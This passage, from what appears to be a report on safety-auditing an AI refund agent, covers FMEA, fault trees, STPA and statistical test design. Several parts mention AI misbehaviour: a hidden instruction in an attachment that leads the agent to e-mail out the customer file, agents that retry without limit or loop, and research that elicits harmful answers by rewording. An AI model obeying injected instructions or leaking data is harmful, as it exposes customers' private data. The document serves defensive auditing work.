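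*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* argues that MAST mainly covers design faults, such as ambiguous prompts, and misses failures that raise no alarm in use. It also cites a catalogue of 63 incidents from live services, including runaway loops and agents that retried without limit. The refund map shows that the same could happen here, because the key to the model service can run up unlimited charges. The FMEA team should add a row for an agent that retries a broken order look-up all night. Lin and Zhang list other failures that are easy to forget, such as staff who stop reacting to alarms because there are too many, but they don't measure how often these happen.

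Real failures often have more than one cause, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for a single failed run. An FMEA row has room for only one cause. Fault trees can handle failures that need several events at once, which Barsalou says FMEA overlooks.

### Fault trees and the arithmetic of five steps

To draw a fault tree, the auditor writes one unwanted event at the top, adds its possible causes below it, and then adds the possible causes of each of those. The branches end at events whose frequency someone can measure or at least estimate. The auditor connects causes to the event above them with an OR gate if any one of them is enough to produce it, or an AND gate if all of them must happen.

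If the causes are independent, meaning that one is no more likely when another has happened, the probabilities combine like this:

AND gate: p₁ × p₂

OR gate: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

If the top event is "something goes wrong with a request," the five steps sit under an OR gate, because a mistake in any one of them is enough to cause it. If each step succeeds 99.5 percent of the time, all five succeed in 0.995⁵ of cases, or 97.5 percent. The other 2.5 percent comes to about 50 requests a day. For the retailer's whole chain to succeed 99.9 percent of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.98 percent of the time, which is one mistake in 5,000. Longer chains fail more often, so an agent that took 20 steps at 99.5 percent each would get all of them right only 90.5 percent of the time.

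The earlier formula for refunds above $500 multiplies the agent's error rate by the reviewers' miss rate. This is an AND gate, because a wrong refund goes out only if the agent makes a mistake and the reviewers miss it. Suppose the agent misjudges 1 percent of large refunds and reviewers miss 20 percent of those mistakes. Then 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002 of large refunds go out wrong, which is twice the limit of one in 1,000. At 40 large refunds a day, that is about one wrong refund every 12 days. The 20 percent is a guess, which the auditors can later replace with a measured rate by planting known errors.

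Both results assume that failures are independent, and they are wrong in opposite directions when that assumption is false. Under the OR gate, mistakes that share a cause fall on the same requests, so fewer requests go wrong. In the extreme case, all five steps fail on the same 0.5 percent of requests, and 10 requests a day go wrong instead of 50. The figure of 50 is therefore close to the worst case for steps with these failure rates.

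Under the AND gate, a shared cause makes things worse. Suppose half of the agent's mistakes on large refunds come from wrong order records, and the reviewers see only the agent's summary of the record. They will miss all of those mistakes, however careful they are. The tree then needs another branch:

- **A wrong large refund goes out** if either of these happens (OR):
  - The order record is wrong, and the agent and the reviewer both rely on it: 0.5 percent
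  - The agent misjudges a correct record and the reviewer misses the mistake (AND): 0.5 percent × 20 percent = 0.1 percent

The total is 0.6 percent, or about one wrong refund every four days. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several parts fail together, so backups don't help. The auditor therefore needs the reviewers' miss rate on mistakes this agent makes, which could be much higher than their miss rate on a mixed set of easy errors.

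AI checkers can also fail from shared causes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents in which the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking that the evidence they received had any substance. In another case, agents that criticised one another's answers dropped a correct minority view. Single cases can't establish how often this happens, but they are reason enough not to multiply two AI models' error rates as if their errors were independent.

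A fault tree is also useful without any numbers. If only OR gates lie between an event at the bottom and the event at the top, the bottom event alone can cause the top one. The retailer has ruled that no single fault may cause a catastrophic leak. The present mail login can send any customer's data anywhere, so one hidden instruction that the agent obeys could cause such a leak. The process therefore breaks the rule, however unlikely the leak is. An AND gate that joins the loss of a database to the loss of its backups may also hide a single fault that causes both, as it would have at PocketOS.

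### Unsafe instructions between parts that work

Neither method would readily find the thief who posts empty boxes. An FMEA team looking for a broken part would find none, because the courier's system and the agent would both be working as specified. A fault tree would include the empty box only if somebody had already thought of it.

STPA, which Leveson developed with colleagues at MIT, treats such an accident as a failure of control. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, divides the method into four stages. The analyst starts with losses, the outcomes that the people concerned refuse to accept. For the refund process these might be:

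- The retailer pays money it doesn't owe.
- A customer doesn't get money the retailer owes.
- A customer's private data reach someone else.

The analyst uses the losses to identify hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss if other conditions were also bad. One hazard is that the agent treats goods as returned when they are not. The corresponding requirement is that the process must not refund goods that the retailer hasn't got back.

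The next stage is the control structure, a map of who or what controls what. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, tell beginners to look for the controllers, the processes they control, their control actions (the instructions they give) and the feedback that comes back. Analysts usually draw boxes with arrows down for instructions and up for feedback. As a table, the refund process might look like this:

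| Controller | Control action | Receiver | Feedback to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund manager | Set rules and limits | Agent | Monthly totals, complaints |
| Agent | Issue refund | Payment tool | Order record, courier's scan, payment confirmation |
| Agent | Request review | Reviewers | Approval or rejection |
| Reviewers | Approve or reject | Agent | Agent's summary |

The last column contains two problems. Reviewers depend on a summary written by the agent they are supposed to check. The refund manager will learn about underpayments from customer complaints, but few customers complain about receiving too much money. Gaps like these seem to be common. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that Google's engineers frequently find missing or inadequate feedback when they introduce STPA to a new team, because software developers spend much less time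 designing feedback than instructions.

In the third stage, the analyst takes each control action and asks when it would be unsafe. There are four types of unsafe control action. For "issue refund", they give:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give the instruction | The agent refuses a customer who returned everything |
| The controller gives the instruction, and it does harm | The agent refunds $240 for an $80 item, or pays for an empty box |
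| The instruction comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent pays $700 before a reviewer has approved it |
| The instruction stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent refunds two of three items and stops, or keeps retrying a payment that went through |

In the last stage, the analyst looks for the reasons. In an article for USENIX, a computing association, Google engineers sort them into four kinds: the controller decides wrongly, it receives wrong feedback or none, its instruction never arrives, or the receiver carries out a good instruction badly. In the case of the empty box, the feedback is unreliable, because a scanned label is weak evidence that the goods are inside. The retailer could fix this by having the agent wait until the warehouse has opened the parcel.

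The same article describes an outage at Google in 2021 with a similar pattern. One program trimmed the computing quota of any service that used less than its share. The usage figure it received for one critical service was far too low, and it calculated a new quota to match, as its designers intended. The system held the cut for several weeks so that someone could step in, but nobody was told about it, and it caused a significant outage when it took effect. Similarly, holding large payments for a day would help the retailer only if someone receives a list of them and has time to read it.

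Mylius proposes that developers of the most capable AI models use STPA. Their published safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussion but no systematic way of finding hazards. To demonstrate the method, Mylius applied it to a published safety argument about an AI agent doing research inside a company, and identified technical, human and organisational causes of harm that were not explicit in the argument. But the argument was only a sketch, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have revealed the same causes.

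### The dispute over STPA

Supporters of STPA say that most accidents in complex systems come from interactions between parts that work as designed, and that FMEA misses these interactions. *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) gives the example of an Airbus A320 whose software blocked the thrust reversers, which help a plane stop, until it detected a landing. The software checked for a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and for wheels turning at 72 knots or more. On one unusual landing, the reversers didn't deploy until nine seconds after touchdown. The pilots couldn't override the software, and the plane ran off the runway, crashed and caught fire.

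A good FMEA team could have written "reversers unavailable after landing" in its table, but it would probably have looked for the cause in a jammed actuator or a dead sensor. STPA requires the analyst to ask when a rule that is working as designed would give the wrong instruction. This seems a sound argument for asking STPA's questions, but it doesn't show how many more accidents STPA would prevent.

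There is less evidence that STPA works better than older techniques such as FMEA. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Doing the analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents", but this is Google's own judgement in hindsight, and no other team did an FMEA of the same system for comparison. The USENIX article reports hundreds of scenarios from analyses that took engineer-weeks each, also without a comparison. *UMich Aero Lecture* claims that controlled studies have found more causal scenarios with STPA than with older techniques, but finding more scenarios is only better if some of the additional ones matter.

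Critics object that STPA produces no probabilities. Mylius replies that expert judgement may be the best available method where data are sparse and the possible harm is severe. In the refund process, that defence works for a mass leak of bank details, which the retailer hopes never to observe, but not for wrong payments, which it can count. The retailer should use STPA to find the empty-box fraud and then measure how often it happens, for example by opening 500 returned parcels, and add the result to the fault tree as its own branch.

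The other objection is that the result depends on the analyst, and the critics have a strong case. Google engineer Theo Klein (2025) describes the method's output in his slides as a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss", but it can be comprehensive only for the control structure that someone has drawn. If the analyst leaves out the courier, the analysis will miss the empty boxes, and none of the later stages will add them.

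Drawing a good control structure is difficult. Holthaus says that teaching people to choose the right level of detail was a major challenge in a two-day workshop, and that beginners need guidance from experts. Google later ran a three-day workshop on the whole method, but only about half of the people who registered came, and most of those who did come did not go on to analyse their own systems. Because the structure is hard to draw well, it is worth having two people draw it separately and compare the results before the analysis goes further. The difficulty is hardly a reason to prefer FMEA, since FMEA scores also vary with the people in the room.

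### Hazard lists written by AI

STPA is repetitive work, so many teams now give parts of it to AI models. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that limits what the model can skip. Ordinary code creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. The four control actions in the refund table would produce 16 slots.

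This ensures that the model considers every combination, but it may still analyse some of them poorly. Tetteh and colleagues had five models analyse an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system, using the same instructions. The tersest model listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and the most thorough listed 183. A retailer that used only the terse model could not tell from its list that another model would have listed about four times as many.

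The researchers then used the tool to analyse its own design, to see whether models would recognise the dangers of AI-assisted safety analysis. The scoring key listed eight principles for governing such a tool, including logging every call to the model and recording the model's version. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all eight, while GPT-4o and its smaller version covered three. The wording of the input also mattered. When the researchers expanded the tool's description from 227 words to 490 without adding any components, coverage rose from three principles to eight. With a 66-word description, coverage was four, so length alone doesn't explain the differences.

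These scores are rough. A program awarded them by searching for key phrases, and when another model judged the same analyses, its agreement with the program was only 0.39 on Cohen's kappa. More importantly, no practising safety engineers assessed the lists, so the study can't show how many of the 183 entries describe real dangers, or how many real dangers all five models missed. Tetteh and colleagues call the tool "an aid to, not a replacement for, expert safety review". In their test of 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, instructions with 21 specific rules raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

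An auditor can reasonably use a model to propose hazards, since a person can discard a bad suggestion in seconds, but shouldn't treat a hazard's absence from the list as evidence that the process is free of it. The auditor can test the model on the retailer's past incidents. For example, the auditor describes the refund process as it was before the database team changed the price field, leaves out what happened next, and sees whether the model lists an order record whose meaning has changed. If the list omits several incidents that the retailer has already had, it probably also omits others that haven't happened yet.

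## How many test runs the evidence needs

Several figures in the fault tree were guesses, such as the share of large refunds that the agent misjudges. Auditors can replace these guesses with counts of failures in test runs, but a small test can miss a failure that happens every day in service. If the agent pays wrongly once in 1,000 requests, it makes two wrong payments a day, yet a test of 100 requests has a 90 percent chance of showing none.

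### What a clean test proves

Suppose the agent's true rate is exactly at the retailer's limit of one wrong payment per 1,000 requests. Each test request goes right with probability 0.999, so n independent requests all go right with probability 0.999ⁿ. The auditor wants a test so long that a process at the limit would rarely get through it without a failure. By convention, "rarely" means 5 percent of the time. For any failure rate p, the length of the test comes from solving:

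(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). The top of that fraction is about −3, and for small p the bottom is close to −p, so:

n ≈ 3 ÷ p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A limit of one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 clean runs, or a day and a half of the refund process's traffic. The limit on leaked customer data is one in a million, which requires 3 million clean runs, or 1,500 days of traffic.

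After 3,000 clean runs, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than one in 1,000, and it could be far lower. Shorter tests leave much higher rates possible. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examines a rule that lets an agent act without approval once people have approved ten of its actions in a row. At the same confidence level, ten clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of 26 percent. The paper also points out that a human was in the loop for those ten runs but won't be for later ones, a difference that its records of past approvals can't account for.

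A test with a few failures can still support the same limit, but it has to include more requests. The last column below gives the chance of passing for an agent that makes one wrong payment in 2,000 requests, half the rate the limit allows.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 | Chance that the better agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
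| 12 | 19,400 | 82% |

The shortest test would therefore fail an acceptable agent almost four times out of five. If the retailer can spare ten days' worth of requests, the longest test in the table is much less likely to fail such an agent. Looser limits take fewer runs to check. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests programs trained by trial and error, needs 45 runs to support a 5 percent limit at 90 percent confidence if none fail, 77 if one fails, and 105 if two fail.

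The auditor has to choose a row before the test starts. Suppose the auditor plans 3,000 runs, sees one failure and carries on to 4,700. A process exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent. Repairing the fault and no longer counting the failure is worse, because the repair may have introduced a new fault. The earlier runs tested the process as it was before the repair, so the count should go back to zero.

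### Drawing cases in the proportions of real use

The calculation assumes that test requests resemble real ones. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described a way to achieve this in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993). An operational profile lists every operation users perform with a system and the probability of each. Slides by Musa (1999) give part of the profile for a telephone service: 18 percent of operations were answered voice calls with no pager involved, 17 percent were similar calls that went unanswered, and 15 percent were faxes. A tester who draws cases in those proportions can estimate the failure rate directly from the results.

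For refunds, the simplest method is to draw requests at random from last month's logs and keep them as customers wrote them, including typing errors and attachments. Neat requests written by testers could give a very different result. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword harmful questions without trying to trick the models under test. For one question, rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

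Many organisations already have a test collection, but *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) warns that existing cases often don't follow the distribution of real use. For example, a collection built from past complaints contains a larger share of difficult requests than real use does. It is useful for finding faults, but its failure rate is a poor estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use.

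The bound also stops applying when the mix of requests changes. Suppose 20 percent of requests are partial returns, in which a customer sends back only part of an order. The agent gets 4 in 1,000 of these wrong and 0.25 in 1,000 of the rest, so its overall error rate is 1 in 1,000. After Christmas, partial returns rise to half of all requests, and the overall error rate rises to 2.1 in 1,000 even though the agent has not changed. An auditor who records the error rate for each type of request can recalculate the overall rate for a new mix. A type of request that nobody has tested, such as returns from a country where the retailer has just opened, needs new test runs.

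An overall bound may also hide a high failure rate in one type of request. A random sample of 3,000 requests contains about 60 refunds above $500. Even if all 60 go right, the failure rate for large refunds could be nearly 5 percent. To show that large refunds meet a limit of one in 1,000, the auditor needs 3,000 of them, which is 75 days' worth. The auditor can sample large refunds more heavily, as long as the overall rate weights them by their actual share of requests.

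### Running the same request again

Because an AI model can answer the same request differently each time, it is tempting to take 600 requests, run each five times and report 3,000 runs. But a request that confuses the agent once will probably confuse it again, so the later runs add less information. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if runs of the same request are no more alike than runs of different ones, and 1 if every run of a request gives the same result. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) uses a correction that Leslie Kish, a survey statistician, published in 1965. For R runs of each request:

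effective sample size = total runs ÷ (1 + (R − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth 3,000 ÷ 3, or about 1,000 independent ones. By the rule of three, a test without failures then supports an upper limit of about 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate, rather than the 1 in 1,000 that 3,000 independent runs would support. This is only approximate, because Kish's correction concerns the precision of an estimated rate. More repeats soon stop helping, because R runs of a request are worth at most 1 ÷ ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, 600 requests are worth at most 1,200 independent runs, however often the auditor repeats them.

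Measured correlations between repeated runs are often higher than 0.5. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74, because models either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80 percent of the problems. Treating the runs as independent made the margins of error for predicting results on new problems about half as wide as they should have been. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Neither study tested agents that handle refunds, so an auditor of such an agent should run each of a few hundred requests two or three times and measure the correlation.

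Repeats can still be good value when new cases are expensive. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs per case that gives the most precision for a fixed budget, which amounts to:

best R = √((1 − ρ) ÷ ρ × cost of a new case ÷ cost of a run)

Suppose a clerk's time to establish the right refund costs $2 per request, and each run costs 8 cents. If the correlation between runs of the same request is 0.5, the best number of runs per request is five. Running 600 requests five times each would cost $1,440. Getting about the same precision with one run per request would take 1,000 requests and cost $2,080. If the retailer already knows the right refunds, adding a new request costs little more than repeating an old one, so the auditor should run each request once.

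### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

In 1993 two papers applied this kind of arithmetic to software that people's lives depend on. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A computer that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

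Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to repair bugs as they appear and project the improvement forward. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, saw similarly diminishing returns in a command and control system, whose average time between failures grew less than fourfold while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Returns diminish because testers first find the faults that show up most often, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to appear.

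The second shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If three versions fail independently, each once in a million runs, two fail together only about three times in a trillion. But to show that the versions fail independently, testers would have to measure how often they fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system. In an experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. A retailer that lets three AI models vote on each refund would have the same difficulty showing that the models fail independently.

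Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000. Their formula for the chance that a system will run for t more hours without failure, after t₀ hours without one, is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). The formula also works for requests. If the refund process has handled 3,000 requests without failure, it has about a 5 percent chance of handling the next month's 60,000 without one. A 1,000-hour test can justify believing that a system will run for a million hours without failure only if there were already strong reasons to believe it before the test.

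These results are less discouraging for refunds than for flight computers. Butler and Finelli noted that testers could demonstrate extreme reliability in a system that handles few inputs and runs much faster in tests than in service. The retailer could run hundreds of copies of its agent in parallel, so 3 million runs needn't take 1,500 days. At 8 cents each, they would cost $240,000. Finding 3 million test cases would be harder, because the retailer receives only about 730,000 requests a year and would have to repeat or invent the rest. A person or a program must also check every result.

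In a 2011 article looking back on their paper, Littlewood and Strigini wrote of cheap simulation in general that, as the number of runs grows, doubts about the test equipment and the checking begin to matter more than the number of runs. Suppose a program looks for leaked data in 3 million letters and would miss one leak in five. If it finds nothing, the upper bound on the leak rate is 1.25 in a million instead of 1 in a million. If the program can't read attachments, the test gives no evidence about leaks in them, however many letters it checks. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who attributed to them a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, beyond which testing is useless. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for.

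### What can fill the gap

One answer is to use evidence from earlier products. If a development team has built ten similar systems and all ten met their targets, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives (10 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or 92 percent, as the chance that the next one will too. That still leaves a one-in-twelve chance of missing the target. The formula also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. An AI model's supplier may have thousands of satisfied customers, but they use other prompts and tools, and many used an earlier version. Combining a good record with a long clean test raises confidence further, but not by much.

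A simpler design helps more because it can remove the need for the impossible test. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler, also of NASA, argue for systems with few interacting parts, so that engineers can analyse failures and apply formal proof. If the retailer limits the mail login to one customer's data, as the FMEA table proposes, the auditor only has to check a short piece of ordinary code, rather than show that a language model will never request the wrong record.

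Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that such code has a particular property, such as that no input makes it open a second record. A proof covers all inputs, which no number of tests can do. But it applies to a formal description of the code and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. If two customers share an account number, one could still receive the other's letter even though a proof about account numbers is correct. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false, so it is hard to judge how much confidence to place in a proof.

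The retailer can also limit the damage from a failure it can't rule out. If the payment tool stops once the day's total reaches twice its usual level, a runaway agent can't empty the bank account overnight. The auditor can test that limit with a handful of oversized batches, because the limit is ordinary code and will treat the next batch the same way. This seems the most practical of the four answers for the refund process, but it doesn't help with harm from a single action, such as a mass leak of bank details.

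When none of this is enough, Littlewood and Strigini say the people responsible should either keep the system out of service or openly accept a weaker requirement. They criticise the practice of demanding an extreme reliability figure and then approving the system because its builders followed good practice. This criticism partly applies to IEC 61508, the safety standard with the four integrity levels. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at the strictest level while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

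### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Civil engineers often plan for events that are missing from their records. A hundred-year flood is a level that a river has a 1 percent chance of exceeding in any year, and an engineer may have only 50 years of measurements. The engineer ranks the yearly peaks and estimates that the highest has a 1 in 51 chance of being reached again in a given year, the second highest 2 in 51, and so on. On a suitable scale, the highest peaks lie close to a straight line, which the engineer extends to 1 in 100.

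*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolated from small tests of AI models in much the same way. The researchers measured the elicitation probability, the chance that a particular query produces the unwanted behaviour, because it varies like a river level even when nothing has gone wrong. One can estimate it by running the query many times, or calculate it for a fixed answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. The researchers converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores, and extended the line to larger numbers of queries.

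Suppose that one refund request in 100 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴) of producing a wrong amount, and that one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance (10⁻³). A straight line on this scale means that the exponent shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in requests, here by a quarter (from 4 to 3). The riskiest of 10,000 requests should therefore have about a 0.6 percent chance (10⁻²·²⁵) of producing a wrong amount, and the riskiest of 100,000 about a 2 percent chance. The auditor would get these estimates from 1,000 requests, perhaps without seeing a single wrong payment.

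Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested their forecasts on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 percent were that close, and 34 percent were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72 percent of the time. In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment, they counted any answer containing a key word and forecast whether the worst query would produce such an answer more than half the time. Those forecasts were correct 75 percent of the time.

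The method assumes that the highest scores will continue along the line and that the small test contains the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures later. Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the forecast queries from the same source, and their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test. If a test includes no attachments with hidden instructions, it can't be used to predict the damage such instructions might do.

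Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, checked the method directly and got worse results. They applied it to real user messages marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. Their analysis suggests that forecasts come out too low when the small test misses rare kinds of input. Jones and colleagues had generated the queries for each substance from a single prompt, so their queries were probably more alike than messages from real users.

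Angell and colleagues estimated the probabilities of harmful answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repetition needs. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. They also accurately forecast the worst results on unseen queries, but they appear to have divided reworded versions of the same 309 questions at random between the test and the forecast. If so, the "unseen" queries closely resembled queries in the test. The sampling method also requires access to the model's weights, which a retailer renting a model doesn't have.

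An auditor of the refund process could still run 1,000 requests 100 times each, plot the requests that fail most often, and extend the line to a month's traffic. If the line predicts failures within that month, the retailer should act on it. A line that predicts no failures is much weaker evidence, because it doesn't account for kinds of request that were missing from the test.

### Matching the sample to the question

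An auditor who wants to know whether a failure can happen should choose the cases most likely to cause it. If one attachment with a hidden instruction makes the agent e-mail out the customer file, and does so again on a second try, the auditor has shown that the failure can happen. But if 5 of 20 such attachments work, that doesn't mean a quarter of refund requests are dangerous, because the auditor wrote the attachments to succeed.

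The strength of the evidence from an unsuccessful search depends on how well the search can find vulnerabilities. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an invented example of a search that succeeds 90 percent of the time against a vulnerable system and 10 percent of the time against a sound one. One unsuccessful attempt then divides the odds that the system is vulnerable rather than sound by nine. Equally strong evidence that a failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000 would require about 4,400 random prompts without a failure. If the search succeeds equally often against both kinds of system, its result doesn't help the auditor tell them apart. The auditor can get some idea of a search's power by planting a known weakness in a test copy and checking whether the search finds it.

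To estimate how often a failure happens, the auditor needs a random sample of requests in the proportions that occur in real use. This takes more requests than a pass-or-fail test. Estimating a failure rate near one in 1,000 to within a quarter of its value, at 95 percent confidence, takes about 61,000 requests, or a month's traffic.

To tell whether the rate has changed, the auditor has to compare two samples, both of which are affected by chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that wrong payments have doubled from one to two per 1,000, the auditor needs about 23,500 requests from before the change and as many from after it. Running the same requests through the old and new versions can reduce these numbers, because a difficult request is then difficult for both. To detect a doubling in data leaks that occur about once in a million requests, each sample would need 23.5 million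 requests, which the retailer would take 32 years to receive.

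## Measuring consistency, sensitivity to wording and confidence

Auditors have to run the same requests several times to find out whether the refund agent fails on the same ones each time, because a failure rate doesn't show this. Suppose two agents each get 90 percent of a difficult set of requests right. One always fails on the same tenth, all of which involve gifts, so the retailer can have a person handle gift refunds. The other gets every kind of request wrong one time in ten, so nobody can tell in advance which customers' requests it will get wrong.

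Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, propose twelve measures for tests of this kind. Each runs from 0 to 1, and they fall under four dimensions that the group found in the standards of aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries:

| Dimension | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; cost |
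| Robustness | Does it cope with changed conditions? | Failing tools; new data formats; reworded requests |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | Does it break rules, and how badly? | Share of cases with no broken rule; severity of violations |

### Running the same request five times

The auditors of the refund process might take 300 past requests and run each one five times on a test copy of the order database and payment tool. They have to restore the database after every run, because otherwise the second run will start with an order that the first has already refunded. They should also use the retailer's normal settings, including the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the supplier allowed it. Results still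 varied, partly because small rounding differences depend on how busy the supplier's servers are. The group warns that agents may be less reliable at higher temperatures than they were in its tests.

If p is the share of runs that go right, the outcome consistency of one request is:

(2p − 1)²

A request that succeeds in four of five runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. A request scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, so auditors have to read the average score alongside accuracy. On GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants, Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists two agents with the same outcome consistency of 0.84, one with 79.2 percent accuracy and the other with 12.9 percent.

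Another common measure is pass^k, the chance that k runs of the same request all go right. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time on each independent run succeeds five times in a row with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. For the two agents in the opening example, five runs of each request would give, on average:

| Agent | Accuracy | pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails on the same tenth of requests | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |
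| Fails one time in ten on every request | 90% | 59% | 0.71 |

Five runs in a row matter to the retailer when a customer keeps asking for a refund, although most ask only once. If the second agent wrongly approves a bad claim one time in ten, a customer who submits the claim five times has a 41 percent chance of getting the money.

If auditors run each request exactly five times, pass^5 is the share of requests that succeeded every time. With more runs, they can estimate it for each request as the share of possible selections of five runs that contain no failures. If a request succeeds in nine of ten runs, half of the possible selections include the failure, so the estimate for that request is 0.5.

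An early version of the paper used a faulty formula for outcome consistency. Any request on which the runs disagreed scored 0, so four right answers in five scored no higher than three. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the group's results page, explains the correction. An auditor can catch errors like this by scoring an imaginary agent whose behaviour is known. The same check shows that the corrected formula gives scores that are too high when there are few runs. An agent that decides every request by tossing a coin ought to score 0, but over five runs it averages 0.2, because some requests will go the same way five times by luck. Over 20 runs it averages 0.05, so auditors should only compare scores based on the same number of runs.

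Two runs can also reach the same refund by different routes. Suppose the agent looks up the order, looks up the customer, checks the rules, pays, and then writes to the customer. On the next run it writes before it pays. Both runs contain the same actions, so they score 1 for the mix of actions. To score the order, Rabanser and colleagues count the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. Here, two edits in a sequence of five give a score of 0.6. The order matters here because an agent that writes first may promise a refund that then fails.

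Much other variation is harmless. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied runs on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated airline or shop customer. When GPT-5 handled airline customers, each extra or missing action that changed the database cut the odds of success by 87 percent. Extra or missing look-ups made no clear difference. Part of this result follows from the scoring, since τ-bench compares the final database with the expected one. But it still suggests that auditors can ignore variation in look-ups and spend their time reading every run in which the payments differ.

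The consistency score for cost is e^(−standard deviation / mean). If a refund costs 8 cents to process on average, with a standard deviation of 4 cents, the score is e^(−0.5), or 0.61. Individual runs are more useful than the score here, because a run that costs 50 times the average may come from an agent stuck in a loop.

### Changing the words but not the request

One customer writes, "Please refund the blue mug from order 4417, which I returned on Monday." Another writes, "sent blue mug back mon, order 4417, refund pls". The agent should pay both the same amount. To test this, Rabanser and colleagues had an AI model, GPT-4o, write five versions of each task as hurried users might, with typing errors, abbreviations and unfinished sentences. They divided accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals and capped the result at 1.

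A person should read the reworded requests before anyone uses them. One of the paper's examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version names France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify them. A rewording of a refund request could similarly omit that the customer returned only one of three items, which would change the correct refund.

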